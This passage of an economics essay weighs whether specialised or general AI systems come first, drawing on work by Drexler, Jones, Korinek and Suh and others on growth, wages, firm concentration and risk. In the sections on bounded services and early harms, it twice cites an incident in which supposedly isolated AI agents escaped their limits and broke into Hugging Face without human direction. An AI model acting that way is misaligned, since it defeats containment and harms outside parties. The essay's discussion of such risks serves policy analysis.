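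The engineer Eric Drexler described the technology in more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and others would develop new services on request. Together they could eventually do almost anything people wanted, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. Gaps in what the services could do would be common in the early years, because the easiest services to build would be those for work with a clear specification and a reliable test.

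Training one broad system may be cheaper than training thousands of narrow ones. Developers have mostly built broad systems since 2019, and the same language model now writes contracts, code and poems. This counts against Drexler's account of how developers would build AI more than his account of how people would use it. Someone who asks a broad model to fix one bug and then closes the program is still using a bounded service.

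Competition could also push firms away from bounded services, because a rival can save time by letting a single agent run the whole project instead of having a person pass work from one service to the next. A collection of bounded systems may also not stay within its bounds, as happened when the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents organised their attack on Hugging Face. Drexler's picture is therefore most plausible where mistakes are expensive enough for firms to pay for strict limits.

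### General systems in a familiar world

Forethought contrasts this path with a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. The world then suddenly faces extremely advanced agents that may be beyond anyone's control. On this path, the payroll company would still employ most of its programmers a month before the breakthrough.

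General systems could also come first, in economic terms, if firms made little use of the jagged ones. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that chatbots will turn into agents resembling "drop-in remote worker replacements". To benefit from a partial system, a firm has to redesign its processes and decide who will do the steps the system can't. An agent that could read the files, join the calls and take over a job as a new remote employee does would need much less preparation. Aschenbrenner thinks such agents may well arrive before firms have finished adopting the earlier systems, so that much of the economic gain comes in one jump.

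A firm that expects this may decide to wait. Suppose a partial system costs $2 million, takes a year to install and then saves $1 million a year. If drop-in workers arrive after two years and make the system worthless, the firm will have had only one year of savings and lost $1 million overall. If they arrive after six years, it will have gained $3 million. The investment makes money only if drop-in workers are more than three years away.

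Software companies have mostly not waited for general systems. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on spending on AI tools and doubled its output of pull requests. But programmers can install a coding tool in minutes, and their work is already on a computer. Waiting makes more sense for a hospital or a bank with decades-old systems, where integrating AI is a large project. Even there, a drop-in AI worker would need access to records, and it would take months to learn what its colleagues know, as a human recruit does.

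### Six differences

The table compares the likely effects of the two orders. Several of these effects depend less on the order than on how fast AI improves and how firms organise their work.

| | Specialised systems first | General systems first |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Gains start early, but scarce human work limits them | Little extra growth at first, then possibly a very fast rise |
| Job loss | Starts with the work AI does well, and may be gradual or sudden | Threatens most occupations at about the same time |
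| Labour's share of income | Can hold up if automation is slow enough | Shrinks towards zero unless people reserve some work for themselves |
| Concentration of firms | Many firms while AI coordinates poorly | A few developers may lead, and giant firms may form if AI coordinates very well |
| Time to adapt | Years, though the problems keep changing | Perhaps only months, after little warning |
| Risk | Misuse and accidents begin early and continue for years | Fewer early harms, but the greatest dangers arrive in an unprepared world |

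### Growth

Jagged AI raises growth before general systems arrive. If it raises annual growth from 2% to 3%, output after 15 years will be about 16% higher than without it.

A fully automated economy could gain as much as this head start in a single year. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy in which machines gradually learn to do more complex tasks. Once they can do every task, output grows by 18% a year, which after one year puts the economy 16% ahead of one growing at 2%. If work on specialised systems delayed general ones by a year, it would cancel out the whole head start. If better coding AI instead brought general systems forward, the economy would gain more on top of the head start.

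The 18% is a result of assumptions about saving and machines:

(0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

Here 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year, 0.04 measures people's impatience, 0.1 is the share of capital that wears out each year, and 2 reflects how much people dislike postponing consumption. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year, growth would be only 8%. Nobody knows how productive robots and data centres would be in an economy that no longer needed workers, so the comparison shows only how quickly a general-first world could catch up.

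### Gradual and sudden job loss

If AI does only some kinds of work, people who lose their jobs can look for jobs that it does badly. Jones points out that there are more radiologists than in 2016 and they earn more, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said then that we should stop training them. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans. Jones expects pay to fall where AI takes over every task in a job, as it might for Uber drivers. General systems would put most workers in the drivers' position, with few other occupations to move to.

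Imas and colleagues show that how quickly AI displaces people depends partly on whether people and AI work in the same firms, so jagged AI wouldn't necessarily displace people gradually, or general AI suddenly. They return to their economy of coders, writers and coordinators, but now assume that people who don't work for a firm get the equivalent of 1, which is also the cost of running a copy of the AI.

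In one path, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96, just below the human coordinators' 0.97, while its coding and writing skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm in the niche market starts with both people and AI, including the equivalent of 4.58 human specialists. It gradually replaces these specialists until none are left when the AI's skills reach about 3.30.

In the other path, the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. People and AI work in separate firms, and all twelve specialists have jobs at first. Each specialist makes 13.8 units in a balanced firm of six. By the paper's formula, each copy in an AI firm makes 12.2 units when its coordination is 0.80 and about 13.7 when it is 0.85. When coordination rises slightly above 0.85, AI firms become cheaper than human ones even if people accept the lowest pay they would work for, and all twelve specialists lose their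 jobs.

"Gradual" here describes how employment changes as AI improves, not how fast it changes over time. The mixed firm loses its last specialist after the AI's skills have risen by only 10%. If developers made that much progress in a month, the firm would lose all its staff in that time.

The sudden drop also depends on what else people can do. When their alternative was worth 0.25, specialists kept working for pay of 0.39 alongside an AI with skills of 12. With an alternative worth 1, they leave as soon as firms can no longer pay them that much. A high minimum wage could have a similar effect, because firms that couldn't cut pay would cut jobs instead. Where pay can fall freely, the same improvement in AI might lead to years of falling wages.

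The AI in both paths is equally good at coding and writing, so we can't directly infer from either path what a jagged AI would do. If an AI firm lacks a skill that customers need, it can't undercut human firms however cheap its code is. But once the AI gains that skill, customers could switch abruptly. In the earlier example of a job with three steps, raising the AI's weakest skill from 1 to 2 moved its overall score from well below the person's to above it. A firm of people could therefore look safe for years, then lose its customers soon after a modest improvement in the AI's weakest skill. A long specialised stage gives people more time to prepare, but only if they know which skill protects them.

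### Labour's share of income

Korinek and Suh's simulations show how wages can collapse before machines can do everything. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and assume that people and machines are equally good at any task machines can do. With one unit of labour, output is

Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do and K is the amount of capital. At the start Φ is 61%, K is 4.6, and workers receive 66% of all income.

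If machines become able to do more tasks but the amount of capital stays the same, the workers they replace move into the remaining tasks and push down wages. Once machines can do 82% of tasks, there are more than enough people for the rest, and some have to compete with machines directly. By then output is 31% higher, but wages have fallen by 64%, to what a unit of capital earns, and workers receive 18% of income.

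Investment can prevent the fall in wages if it keeps pace with automation. When there is plenty of capital for the automated tasks, the work left to people becomes the scarce part of production again. At Φ = 80%, wages would be back at their starting level if capital had grown from 4.6 to about 8.1.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | What happens to output and wages |
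|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% |
| General systems in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; growth eventually reaches 18% |
| General systems in five years | Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner |
| A burst of automation with many hard tasks left over | Wages collapse early but start to recover around year nine |

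The last scenario is closest to specialised systems coming first. AI quickly takes over many cognitive jobs, but a long tail of tasks remains for people. Wages collapse much as they do when general systems arrive in five years, and workers wait several years for investment to catch up. By contrast, workers in the 20-year scenario do slightly better at first but end up much worse off. So a specialised stage doesn't by itself protect wages.

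The lasting effect depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep pace with output in the long run if machines take over less than 9% of those tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. Above 18%, wages fall to what a unit of capital earns. Jones and Tonetti estimated a historical rate of 1.7% a year, far below both thresholds. But the thresholds come from the same assumptions as the 18% growth rate, and would be lower if machines were less productive.

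These simulations treat all workers as identical and able to change tasks immediately. In reality, nurses' pay might hold up better than in the model, while copywriters who can't retrain quickly might do worse. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ, a shrinking group of stars earns more and more while most people's skills lose their value, and this could go unnoticed for years if we look only at the average wage.

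Scarce natural resources could also cause wages to fall even if the transition is slow. If minerals or other fixed inputs receive 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though people always have some tasks that machines can't do. Because the supply of these inputs is fixed, extra machines are less productive, and investment can't keep up with automation.

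Societies could keep some jobs for people after general systems arrive. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Requiring a licensed engineer's signature might have the same effect. But buyers or taxpayers would have to pay for work that machines could do more cheaply. Slowing automation would also help workers, but society would give up a growing fraction of output.

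### Concentration of firms

Whether a few firms dominate depends mainly on how well AI coordinates. In the model by Imas and colleagues, better coding and writing don't change the best size for an AI firm, so a jagged AI that coordinates poorly would leave room for many firms. A general AI that coordinated only as well as people do would also leave room for many firms.

A giant firm would have a large cost advantage only if AI's coordination rose well above 1. General systems might reach that level, but so might specialised ones that can't negotiate with a client.

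The AI industry could become concentrated even if the industries that use AI don't. If one developer started an intelligence explosion well before its competitors, it might have no serious rival in general systems. The market looks more open now. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis studied data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (abstract reprinted in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). They found that the leaders changed often and no model dominated across all uses. Openly published models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

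We would expect this while models have different strengths. If one system were best at nearly everything, buyers would have less reason to use several, although cheap open models could still limit what its owner charged. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models, so its data may overstate how competitive the market is.

### Time to adapt

Governments need time to change tax systems, train inspectors and decide who is liable when an AI makes a mistake. If AI's effects stayed modest until general systems arrived, governments would have little reason to start this work before then. Forethought recommends preparing for that case by planning how to automate safety research and coordinate a slowdown. In an economy already turbocharged by AI, voters would care much more about it, so plans that need strong political support might become realistic. But governments might also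 fall behind industry, and different groups might hold power by the time general systems arrived.

Even if AI stayed jagged for 15 years, society might have less time than that to adapt to each problem. Forethought points out in a newsletter version of its article *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* that smartphones and automated translation went from niche products to widespread use in less than a decade. A government could spend five years writing rules for code-writing agents and find that firms had already moved on to agents that negotiate contracts.

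AI could also help institutions adapt. Forethought describes a third path, "epistemics first", in which AI changes how people find information, make decisions and work together before it transforms the economy. A system that excels at writing could summarise evidence for a parliament or help opposing groups draft a compromise. It could also mislead many people at once, so this path helps only if people can tell which systems to trust.

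The right preparations depend partly on whether specialised or general systems come first. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense while there is well-paid work that AI does badly, but much less sense once general systems can do the new jobs too. Income support could help in either case. The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would arrive, so even an accurate forecast of its arrival wouldn't settle which policies to choose. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues for policies that can adapt as events unfold, which seems sensible when forecasts differ this much.

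Jones wants societies to use the intervening years to reduce the risk of catastrophe. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that sum would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. He proposes a much smaller start of $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US GDP. He acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much safety the money would buy. A long specialised stage could help researchers find this out, because they could test safety measures on real systems before relying on them for general ones.

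### Do the harms come before the benefits?

Jones also argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its harms forward. In a chain of ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time, perfecting one step raises the chance of overall success by less than one percentage point, but destroying one step stops the whole chain. Jones worries that a malicious person could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

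The blog Future Economist, reporting on one of his lectures, concludes that most benefits require automating every task in a chain, while harm requires only limited use of AI. This slightly overstates the contrast, since firms gain something from cheaper code even if people do all the other steps. Still, if jagged AI comes first, people could face serious attacks years before they see the largest improvements in living standards.

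But attackers have weak links too. Suppose an attack requires five steps and the attacker has a 20% chance of completing each. The attack would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. An AI that made three of the steps certain would raise the chance of success 125-fold, to 4%, but the attacker would still usually fail at one of the other two.

An attack with a 3% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because defenders learn from failures and every attempt may fail at the same step. Even so, early harm seems most likely where an attack is almost entirely digital and easy to repeat, such as stealing data or money. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus would still need materials and laboratory skill, unless a hacked lab supplied them. A general system with capable robots could remove those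 obstacles too.

Many essential services also have substitutes. If one bank's payment system fails, customers can often use another bank, so an attacker would have to break several systems or find one that all the banks share. Defenders can also use AI to look for faults before attackers find them. But they have to test each repair to make sure it breaks nothing else, which takes some of the scarce human time that is also needed for code review. Attackers don't have to take this care, so an AI that writes code far faster than people can check it could favour them for a time, even if both sides have the same model.

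The attack on Hugging Face supports the first part of Jones's argument. AI agents broke into a real company while AI's effect on overall growth was still small. No criminal directed them, so accidents as well as misuse can happen early. But breaking into one company is much less serious than shutting down a financial system, and we can't infer from this incident how common more serious attacks will be.

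The early harms of jagged AI would add to the dangers of general systems, because a specialised stage only delays those dangers. In SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, Jones suggests that very fast growth and existential risk may occur together, because both depend on extremely capable AI. If he is right, a world that developed general systems first would have fewer early harms but would then face the greatest dangers with little experience of managing them.

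### The case for each order

The best argument for having specialised systems first is that people can learn from mistakes while most mistakes are still small. A firm that finds its agents ignore their limits can change how it supervises them before it relies on them for everything. Workers still have skills that firms need, which gives them some bargaining power over new rules. Forethought considers the silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous because people would meet superintelligent agents without the tools and experience that earlier changes could have given them.

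This argument assumes that the lessons carry over to later systems. Reviewers can often find mistakes in an AI's code today because they understand the work better than it does, but this may stop working once a system's understanding exceeds theirs. Lessons about organisation are more likely to carry over. An agency that has learned to investigate AI accidents, or a company that can shut down thousands of agents quickly, would find those abilities useful however capable the agents are.

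The case for developing general systems first is that doing so would avoid a long period of strain. Fifteen years of falling wages for some occupations and frequent attacks on software could leave a society less trusting, even if it was richer. Forethought warns that very rapid economic growth could enlarge the unemployed class, lead small elites to make decisions in secret, and even cause wars over new technologies. A government facing these problems might handle general systems worse than today's would. Laws written for jagged AI could also keep requirements that no longer help, such as human review that has become a formality.

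Some people would add that general systems could bring great benefits sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on GDP. This is a reason to develop AI sooner, but not to develop general systems before specialised ones. Specialised systems might also find some of the treatments, though people would still have to run the clinical trials.

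If general systems arrive at the same time either way, having specialised systems first looks better as long as the early harms are recoverable and people act on what they learn from them. It looks worse if people are briefly alarmed by each incident and then return to their old practices, because society would suffer the harms and still be unprepared.

Forethought thinks people may be able to influence whether specialised or general systems come first by investing more in some technologies than in others. Even without changing the order, they could make the specialised stage safer. For example, better tools for testing and installing software fixes would reduce the attackers' advantage and lighten the workload of the reviewers whose time limits what firms can gain from AI.
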